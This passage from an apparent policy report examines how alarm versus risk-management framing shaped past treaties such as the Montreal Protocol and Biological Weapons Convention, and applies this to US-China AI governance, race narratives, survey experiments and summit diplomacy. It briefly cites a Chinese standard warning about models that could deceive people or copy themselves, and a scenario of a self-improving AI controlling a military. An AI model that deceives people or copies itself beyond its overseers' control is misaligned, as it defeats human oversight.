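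By Corry's definitions, though, the Montreal Protocol looks more like risk-based framing. Environment officials and diplomats negotiated it, and no government suspended its normal procedures. The preamble refers to "precautionary measures". Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had set the Antarctic hole aside because nobody yet knew what caused it, and had worked from older forecasts of gradual ozone loss and more skin cancer. In the United States, a lawsuit by an environmental group had pushed the Environmental Protection Agency to decide whether to regulate CFCs. The main producers preferred global rules to stricter rules for Americans alone, and they expected to sell the substitutes. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026), a study of AI and middle-sized powers, attributes the protocol's success to broad cooperation among many kinds of participants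 and contrasts this with the arms race talk that surrounds AI.

The dates fit the risk-based explanation better for the first agreement, but alarm may have played a larger role in the later ones. Aircraft measurements linked CFCs to the ozone hole only in the weeks around the signing, and an international panel reported in March 1988 that ozone was also falling over the northern hemisphere. Governments started with modest limits and tightened them as the evidence grew stronger, agreeing on a full phase-out in 1990. This matters for AI because governments can start with a moderate treaty without first convincing everyone of the worst case.

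Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk management, and the Montreal Protocol supports them better than the American texts they studied, which include no treaty outcomes. But ozone was an easier problem than AI. CFCs came from a small industry, substitutes were on the way, and no country weakened its military by giving up CFCs. Compliance was also easy to verify, because anyone can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

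### Biological weapons: a ban on national grounds

Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* recounts that several major powers had biological weapons programs by the Second World War and that Japan used such weapons in China. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons. He framed them as a shared threat, saying that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction", but the internal review behind the decision had weighed national interests.

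Officials and scientific advisers had made three main arguments against biological weapons. Germs were unreliable, since they depended on the weather, took days to act and might infect the attacker's own side. The United States could already deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. And because biological weapons were cheap, they could give poor countries a power to kill that only rich ones had, so the United States would be better off if nobody developed them. Thousands of sheep had also died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial in 1968, which had turned the public against both chemical and biological weapons.

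Washington saw almost no loss in giving up biological weapons even if Moscow kept developing them, so, in the terms of the trust dilemma, it did not need to trust Moscow. National security framing led to restraint here because it presented the weapon as the problem, which is how advocates of AI limits would like security officials to see superintelligence. Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand to deal with chemical weapons at the same time. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972. *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* calls it the first multilateral agreement to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and by May 2025 it had 189 members.

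Governments found the treaty easy to sign because they thought germ weapons were nearly useless. For the same reason, they saw little danger if others cheated, and they left the treaty without inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Soviet leaders did not share the American view of the weapons and secretly expanded their program soon after signing. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the program who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. In 1979, anthrax accidentally released from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Belfield's objection is therefore sound if success means ending the danger. The treaty did end any chance of reviving the American program, and no government now openly defends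 having such weapons.

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator argued that the visits would not catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biological defense programs. The objection had some basis. In September, *The New York Times* revealed secret American defensive projects, including one in which the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025), a paper from a Washington arms control group, traces the difficulty of verification to the treaty's definition of a biological weapon, which depends on intent. The definition can cover any new technology, but inspectors cannot observe intent, and the same equipment can make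 a vaccine or a weapon.

The best natural test of alarm came in October 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five Americans weeks after the September 11 attacks. Fear of biological weapons was probably higher than ever before, and Congress multiplied spending on defenses against them. But at the treaty's review conference in December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year. Alarm had brought money, as it had with disease, but it did not revive the talks. American officials feared terrorists and hostile states such as Iraq, and they did not believe that an inspection agreement with those states would protect the United States.

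Accusations between rivals have since both damaged the talks and helped restart them. In 2021 China and Russia complained that the 2001 negotiations had stopped when "consensus was almost reached" and alleged that the United States ran more than 200 laboratories abroad, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in Georgetown University's journal of international affairs. The article's second part describes how Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of joint weapons work in 2022, and pursued the claim at the UN after a formal meeting failed to settle it. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) lists these charges among the events that led members back to discussing verification. Later in 2022 members set up a working group to consider new measures, including legally binding ones. By August 2025 the group had made progress on a draft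 final report, and in September President Trump promised American leadership in enforcing the treaty, according to *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025). The rivalry had helped bring governments back to talks, the first rung, more than twenty years after they had come close to the fifth.

### Selection and small numbers

A list of signed treaties can refute the claim that alarm is necessary for a binding treaty, since one made without alarm is enough. It can't show how often alarm leads to a treaty, because most failed alarms don't appear on it. The failures discussed here are the famous ones. Both Sears's list and the table also omit dangers that nobody announced or regulated.

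The table also can't separate the effect of alarm from the difficulty of the problem, since limits on carbon dioxide threaten whole economies, while limits on CFCs affected a few products. In hindsight, ozone loss may seem a manageable risk partly because the treaty worked. The comparison also depends on a few judgments, such as how to classify ozone. Alarm has one clear success among the binding treaties in the table if ozone counts as an emergency, and none if it counts as a managed risk.

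The evidence for Sears's claim about the great powers is better, but thin. Five of the ten agreements set legal limits on both Washington and Moscow: those on Antarctica, outer space, biological weapons, ozone and chemical weapons. All five came when relations were easing. If relations were easing in about half of the years between 1955 and 2000, chance alone would put all five in those years one time in 32. But the space and biological treaties belong to one long détente, and the ozone and chemical treaties to the thaw that began under Gorbachev. That leaves three separate periods, and the probability rises to one in eight. Whether relations were easing in 1959, when the Antarctic Treaty was signed, is also open to doubt. Khrushchev visited the United States that September, ten months after issuing an ultimatum over Berlin, and someone who gave more weight to the ultimatum would count four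 treaties out of five.

None of the ten treaties limited a weapon that both leading powers were then competing to build and expected to be decisive. The closest case is the Biological Weapons Convention, given how Soviet planners viewed those weapons, and the Soviet Union signed it and then violated it.

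## Text analysis: who frames AI as a security threat, and how

In the comparison of ten agreements, rating the alarm before a treaty as "strong" or "some" is a matter of judgment. For AI, several researchers have counted or coded the words that officials, scientists and companies use. Their work helps show whether people who warn about AI usually mean a danger to everyone or a danger from China.

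### Two vocabularies in American documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells took their 25 texts from US government bodies, scientific organizations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labeled passages using a set of 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

"Adversary" appeared alongside "militarization" 18 times but alongside "regulation" only once. "Catastrophic" appeared alongside "control" 41 times and never alongside "militarization". The texts rarely discussed an enemy and rules for developers in the same passage.

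The sharpest contrast is between two official documents. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67 percent of all codings and "regulation" 3.34 percent. In President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, "militarization" made up 1.60 percent and "regulation" 20.32 percent. The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that security bodies tend to name an adversary, while the White House and civilian departments tend to describe risks they can manage.

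That explanation is plausible, but the two documents also come from different presidencies and from before and after ChatGPT's release, since the study cites the commission's 2019 interim report. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find the evidence inconclusive on whether the president made the difference, because some of Donald Trump's first-term orders also used the milder language. The highest share of "militarization", 43.7 percent, came from the Congressional Research Service, a research office with no military mission. Its report was about AI and national security, so an author's assignment may matter as much as the institution. The study also doesn't report checking whether a second coder would have labeled the passages the same way.

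Scientific and technical bodies mostly described AI as a threat to humanity. Besides the extinction statement, the main examples are declarations from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class these as risk-based because the scientists ask for research and regulation without exceptional measures. That classification is debatable, since the 2023 declaration, quoted in Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), called for red lines that would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system" if crossed, and for governments to keep the capacity to enforce this. The signatories focused on humanity partly because Chinese and American scientists could hardly have agreed on a text that named either country as the enemy. American experts writing for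 an American audience, such as Aschenbrenner, sometimes did name an enemy country.

### When national alarm protects other countries

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that national framing can serve global safety if all states share the danger. A government that fears AI-designed pathogens might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more strictly. It would be acting to protect its own citizens, but people elsewhere would be safer too. The same reasoning applies to cyberattacks by criminals and to loss of control. Governments may even share a motive to keep the means of mass violence out of private hands. When officials mainly fear a rival, however, national framing worsens the security dilemma.

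The coding does not test this argument, since the 25 texts don't record how foreign governments responded. A domestic rule that happens to protect foreigners is not itself cooperation, though it may make an agreement easier to reach. The argument is strongest for biological weapons, which most governments consider nearly useless to themselves. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because an AI model that finds software flaws is useful to intelligence agencies even though it is dangerous when criminals have it.

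In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), AI models sorted 883 policy documents by theme, and their labels differed mainly on whether a document belonged under "national security" or "safety and security". A text on cybersecurity fits the first category if it stresses hostile states and the second if it stresses testing and audits. Any count of how often governments "securitize" AI therefore depends on how the researcher separates the two categories.

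### The same words in Beijing, Brussels and Washington

Governments can use the same words about AI while worrying about different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms occur within 15 words of one another in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. In the EU texts, the term most closely tied to "safety" was "health", as in rules for consumer products. In the American texts it was "robustness", an engineering term for a system's ability to keep working under stress. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was tied most closely to "stability".

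Guo and Zhang conclude that coordination fails because the three governments are regulating different things under one name. This is a useful warning about joint declarations on "AI safety", but it claims too much, because governments with different vocabularies could still agree on a specific danger, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen. The findings also depend on the choice of documents. The best-connected terms in Guo and Zhang's American texts include "privacy", "education" and "employment", with no mention of a rival. They would have found something very different in the security commission's report.

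Wasil and Durgin looked for those dangers in public statements about extreme AI risks by officials, scientists and company leaders in the United States and China, and found similar fears in both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default be catastrophic. A Chinese standards committee told companies to be careful with models that could deceive people or copy themselves. A group of US senators warned that AI could help someone build biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

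The Chinese and American documents also differ clearly. The same Chinese standard lists, among the main security risks, content that might encourage people to overthrow the socialist system. China's official proposals stress equal access to the technology, while an American bill called for alliances of "like-minded" countries to set common standards.

Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that such views exist in both countries but not that they are common. They acknowledge that their search was not systematic and that they cannot tell from public statements what is discussed in private. Some of the speakers use more than one framing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI without safeguards might threaten "humanity as a whole", and has called for tighter controls on chip exports because China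 might overtake the United States.

### How the race story grew

Researchers began warning about the AI race narrative soon after it appeared. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, argued that the narrative itself could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. They also acknowledged that it reflected real changes, such as China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

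A 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim traces who told the story of an AI race and what they wanted. Liu's article based on the paper, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* in Transformer, starts with China's 2017 national AI plan. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in government funding. A congressional commission recommended a similar American project seven years later.

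| Period | Who invoked the race | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | OpenAI; Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg | Government funding; fewer limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2019–2021 | Defense officials, Palantir, Scale AI, the security commission | More military AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies |
| 2022–2024 | Biden officials, Anthropic, Aschenbrenner | Controls on chip exports to China, more computing power at home |
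| 2024–2025 | Trump officials, OpenAI, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, a group funded by Meta | Less regulation, more data centers, and in Nvidia's case freer chip exports |

Companies used the story of competition with China most directly to oppose regulation. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests on the most powerful models. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes the same argument being used in debates over antitrust, privacy law and public subsidies.

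Officials used the idea of an AI race with China to justify opposite policies on chip exports, so knowing that an official believed in the race was not enough to predict their position. The Biden administration restricted exports to stop China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Under Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that America would win if the world ran on its technology, so it should sell chips widely. Nvidia, which makes the chips, agreed.

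*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that talk of danger to humanity can also serve companies. In its account, AI developers invoke both an arms race and speculative existential risks to replace the strict safety limits that engineers set for nuclear plants and weapons with looser ones of their own. This criticism fits talk of an arms race better than talk of existential risk, because the scientists at the 2023 dialogue did not ask for looser standards. They asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and to show regulators that their systems would not cross the red lines.

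### The "AI cold war" and its defenders

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications and major policy documents. It traces the phrase "AI cold war" to a *Wired* article of October 2018. According to the paper, "AI race" and "AI competition" can describe ordinary rivalry, while "AI cold war" and "AI arms race" present the other country as a threat that calls for exceptional measures. By that test, Sacks's framing of AI as a contest for market share is milder than that of Scale AI's Alexandr Wang, who bought a newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

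He and Heeks find three main criticisms of the phrase "AI cold war" in the literature: that it exaggerates China's abilities, that it benefits technology companies and defense contractors, and that it does harm by encouraging militarization, discouraging joint research and pressing other countries to choose sides. Some of the evidence that it exaggerates China's abilities is now out of date. One author counted 61 notable American AI models against 15 Chinese ones, but that was before January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as some leading American ones. The search results may also have overrepresented critics, because scholars who write about such a loaded phrase often do so to dispute it.

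Liu reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project. This last point is the strongest evidence, because a government could leave a secret program out of its published plans. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent.

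This evidence counts against the claim that China is racing to build AGI, which is narrower than the claim that China and the United States are military rivals. American officials who doubt that superintelligence is coming can still worry about the Chinese army's plans for what it calls "intelligentized warfare". They can also point to Xi Jinping's 2018 order to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records while criticizing race talk. AI has civilian and military uses, and nobody knows yet how far the military uses will go.

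Several critics concede much of this. Liu writes that some advocates of the race story are true believers with legitimate concerns. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real and calls Washington's concerns genuine, but thinks the strategy built on them could be worse than the threat. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke regard some rivalry as inevitable. A company's financial interest is a reason to check its claims about China, but it doesn't make them false. The interests also overlap, since Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research centers that Liu links to Biden's China policy, as the article discloses.

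### Who was listening

Counting words can't show whether anyone accepted the warnings. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that acceptance will vary with experience. People who use commercial AI at work can check claims about its dangers against what they know, but nobody has experience with a superintelligent system to check such claims against. The hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it requires asking people.

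Some of the best-documented appeals seem to have failed, or to have succeeded for other reasons. One official who heard Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as the advertisers had hoped, but his stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for.

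Public documents also don't always show what the people who wrote them were thinking. The study uses the 2023 executive order as its model of risk-based language. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios journalists who recalled that Biden's senior officials were far blunter in private and brought every conversation about AI back to beating China. If that is right, the order's wording is weaker evidence of the administration's motives than the coding suggests.

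There is even less evidence about foreign listeners. Liu describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The account comes from Samm Sacks, an American researcher who attended the meeting and is a critic of the race framing, and it records one person's view at one meeting.

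## Survey experiments: what framing does to public support for cooperation

Survey experiments can test whether warnings about AI change people's opinions, but few have asked about cooperation with China. The best known took place in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release.

### One news story, four versions

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults. All of them read that analysts saw an "AI arms race" beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on systems for surveillance, weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that some military and industry leaders wanted the United States to spend much more to stay ahead, and that a National Security Council official had likened China's effort to the Manhattan Project in a leaked memo.

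The other two groups read that countries in an AI race might deploy military AI they could not control and cause catastrophic accidents. One group also read Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The other read Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but that people could also use it for good if they managed it properly.

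Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The table shows average scores on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), calculated from the published percentages and excluding "don't know" answers.

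| Message added | Agree on military investment | Average score | Agree on cooperation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 0.62 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalism | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.44 |
| War risks (Musk) | 46% | 0.43 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity (Hawking) | 50% | 0.61 | 51% | 0.60 |

Zhang and Dafoe found a statistically significant effect only for the war message, and only on military investment. They write that it lowered agreement by 27 percent, but the share of people who agreed fell by about three percentage points. The average score fell from 0.62 to 0.43, or about 31 percent, so the 27 percent is probably also a relative fall in the average score, calculated slightly differently. The relative change looks large because the starting average was close to zero. The drop was less than 5 percent of the scale's four-point range, and the report's summary says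 only that the message "slightly decreases" support.

Even this result is shaky. By a rough calculation, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.5 percent of the time. But the experiment made six comparisons (three messages on each of two statements), and the probability that at least one would look this strong by chance is about 9 percent. The Hawking message adds to the doubt, because it shared its main paragraph with the Musk message and had almost no effect. Perhaps the words "World War Three" produced the effect, or perhaps the Hawking quotation was too hopeful to alarm anyone.

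Neither the rivalry framing nor the two shared-threat framings reliably changed support for cooperation. However, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, because with about 500 people in each group, the difference between two percentages has a margin of error of about six points. Every group also read about an arms race with China, so the experiment shows how extra alarm affects people who have just heard about the race, not how the idea of a race affects people who haven't.

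Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Many people saw no conflict between building up military AI and cooperating with China. But a Chinese official would see both the American military spending and the offer to cooperate, and in the trust dilemma this is how each side comes to expect the other to race.

### Crisis scenarios in small samples

More recent pilot studies used a crisis scenario instead of a news story. In one, the 42 participants were members of a chat channel for an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. About half of them imagined being president of the United States and learning that a Chinese AI had begun rapidly improving itself and would soon control China's military. Their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike, and 38 percent of the participants in this group authorized it.

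All 42 participants then estimated how likely the United States and China were to reach four kinds of agreement within 100 years. Those who had read the scenario gave higher estimates for all four, by 5 to 9 percentage points. For example, they put the chance of mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centers at 28 percent, against 23 percent in the control group. The four results together had about a 4 percent probability of arising by chance. Even if the effect is real, it is an effect on what people expect governments to do, and someone may expect an agreement without wanting one.

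Two later studies, with 39 and 40 Americans, measured attitudes and found no significant effect. One led people through questions about whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI. The other used a similar crisis scenario, in which 90 percent of conservatives and 20 percent of liberals authorized a strike on China, but the two groups' views on cooperation did not differ significantly. Support was already very high, so a message had little room to raise it. Agreement that no single country should control superintelligent AI averaged more than 6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

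With about 20 people in each group, a study can usually detect only a very large effect, close to a full standard deviation (the typical distance of an answer from the average). The war message in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment moved opinion by about a sixth of a standard deviation, which would take nearly 600 people in each group to detect reliably. The pilots therefore provide little evidence about whether a crisis makes the public more cooperative.

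### Larger experiments since 2025

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it was already causing, or praised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which still concerned them much more. This is good evidence that shared-threat framing can raise the public's estimate of the danger, but Hoes and Gilardi did not measure support for an agreement with another country.

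Worry also doesn't necessarily lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilizing them in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. Advocates could use those two themes to win domestic rules, but neither obviously calls for a treaty.

The largest recent experiment on international rules is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents repeatedly chose between two AI regulation proposals whose features varied at random. A proposal could favor safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and operate nationally or internationally.

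Safety had the largest effect on people's choices. They chose safety-first proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44 percent, a gap of 12 points. The gap between international and national rules was only about three points. It was wider for AI in warfare, where people may see more need for other countries to follow the same rules.

Respondents in the two countries that matter most for frontier AI did not share the preference for international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in leading countries are less willing to accept international rules because of their competitive position, as research on trade and environmental politics has also found. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, because everyone in the experiment read the same balanced account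 of AI's benefits and risks. People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, but those beliefs were not randomly assigned, so something else may explain the link.

People who see more risk in AI can also be more willing to let armies use it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, found this in a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, although they had predicted the opposite. They suggest that some people may treat the risks as a reason their country needs the technology. This was a survey, not an experiment, and people who saw AI as beneficial were even more supportive. Weapons that kill without human control were the least popular use in every country, so a limit on them might win public support even where military AI in general is popular.

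### An experiment on legislators

In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information and some only described the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. The Schiffs counted who clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar.

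Stories about topics such as growing competition between the United States and China, or a man wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, raised engagement by 30 percent, according to an extract in The Living Library. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the research team's own summary, adds that ethical harm interested state legislators of both parties as much as economic competition did. This suggests that politicians respond to more than talk of China. But a click is a very weak sign of support, and state legislators don't negotiate treaties. The experiment also took place before talk of an AI race was as prominent in Washington as it is now.

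### What Americans and Chinese students tell pollsters

Ordinary polls can't isolate the effect of a message, but they show what people already think. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 adults surveyed in spring 2025 rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale of 0 to 10, and 37 percent rated it 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, suggests that people feel less strongly. It found that 43 percent thought American leadership was extremely or very important, including 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats. It also found that 36 percent thought China was ahead, while 12 percent thought the United States was.

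These views coexist with support for regulation. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. A majority chose stricter rules, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Yet in the firm's March 2025 survey a majority also wanted to slow China's AI development. Voters who would accept a Chinese lead in exchange for safety at home may still not accept foreign inspectors.

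*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) used the same RAND survey to ask whom people would trust to manage advanced AI. "None of the above" was the most popular answer, but more than half of those who chose an option picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. Each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring AI was associated with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership was associated with about 14 percent higher odds of choosing the US government, but not with significantly lower odds of choosing a multinational partnership. This pattern resembles the difference between shared-threat and rivalry framing, although the survey can't show that either concern caused people's choices.

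Distrust of China is a bigger obstacle than dislike of agreements. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a US campaign group, 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. The group also asked people how fast the United States should develop AI, before and after they considered the threat of Chinese leadership. Support for developing it as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent. That rise is much larger than any in the randomized experiments, but the poll had no comparison group, and people who have just heard one side of an argument can often guess which answer the pollster wants.

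Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes conservative men who worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. Their fear of China was a reason to want a treaty binding both countries, and would become a reason to race only if they thought such a treaty impossible.

Question wording can change the results. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight versions of the question, and the version about testing for national security was the least popular. The versions described somewhat different policies, so the security label may not explain the lower support.

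Chinese public opinion is harder to measure. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. About 61 percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Only 17 percent thought AI could threaten the human race, so most of those who saw a need for cooperation can't have been motivated by fear of extinction. Corvino and Li warn that students may have hidden their real opinions, since the state favored cooperation and respondents gave their WeChat IDs to get paid. The students were also an elite group and shouldn't be taken to represent the country.

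### From respondents to governments

Even a clear public preference may not change policy. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a modest majority among voters is not enough. Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others, and officials mostly come from that group.

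Politicians also hear different arguments from those that persuade voters. A poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers that wants AI regulated, found guardrails more popular than leading China in technology. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a disconnect between voters and people in power. Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If so, rivalry framing may work mainly on the few hundred people who write laws and budgets, whom these surveys hardly reach.

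Survey respondents also read a message only once, usually from a stranger, and answer a minute later. Outside the survey, they hear a claim many times over years, often from politicians they already support, and they hear people argue against it. *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) describes an experiment with 3,281 Americans, designed around the idea that people may judge a foreign threat by which party warns of it. The messenger may matter for AI too. Musk was a less partisan figure in 2018 than he is now, so the same quotation might divide readers today.

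Years of repetition could have larger effects than a survey can detect. Repetition could also make a new message look weak, because the control group has already absorbed it. By 2026 few Americans can be unaware of a contest with China over AI, so an experimenter who adds one more paragraph about it will probably find little effect, even if the original story changed many minds.

These experiments also leave out the foreign audience. To test how rivalry talk in Washington affects expectations in Beijing, researchers would have to show American speeches to Chinese respondents, ideally officials, and ask what they think the United States will do. Zhang and Dafoe planned to survey people in China about cooperation, but they surveyed only Americans in their 2018 experiment.

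## The diplomatic record on AI since 2023

Since 2023, officials have discussed AI with foreign governments at four global summits, at the United Nations, and in talks between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. These meetings have produced many declarations and, in 2026, a promise of an incident channel between the two countries, but no binding limit on what either may build.

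### Bletchley and the safety institutes

The first AI summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on November 1 and 2, 2023. Expert warnings prompted it, as no AI system had yet done serious damage. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and the extinction statement followed in May. In July the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI, where Russia questioned whether anyone knew enough about the risks to call them a threat to stability. A week before the summit, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, repeated the extinction warning in a speech but told people not to lose sleep over it.

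Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 despite objections from within his own party. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. It warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but committed the signatories to little beyond research and more meetings. The summit's one practical measure was an agreement on the second day that governments should help test new models before release, which leading companies made with a smaller group of governments that did not include China.

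Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to do this kind of testing. The British institute grew out of a task force with £100 million, and by 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year. The American institute was part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department, and Congress gave the institute $10 million for 2024. Alarm brought money quickly in Britain, as it had for disease, but it brought far less in the United States, where most of the leading developers work.

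### From San Francisco to Lima

Two weeks after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to hold official talks on AI. Fudan University traces the two governments' AI dialogue to that meeting. The presidents also restored military contacts that China had cut in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, so the AI agreement was part of a wider repair of relations.

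American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The Biden administration never held a second round.

At the Seoul summit a week later, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds, such as for help with chemical or biological weapons, but the Chinese government did not sign. The companies' promises were more specific than anything in the Bletchley text, but they were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

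The two governments went further in Lima on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, in a statement both governments published. This required little of them, since neither had said it wanted AI to make that decision, and the statement included no means of verifying compliance. But it named a specific act that both would avoid, which the Bletchley Declaration had not done. No recent AI incident had prompted the statement, and Biden had two months left in office.

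The UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, one led by the United States and one by China, and each government supported the other's. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, the only binding treaty on AI from this period, also involved little talk of emergency, and it exempts defense.

### Safety out of favor

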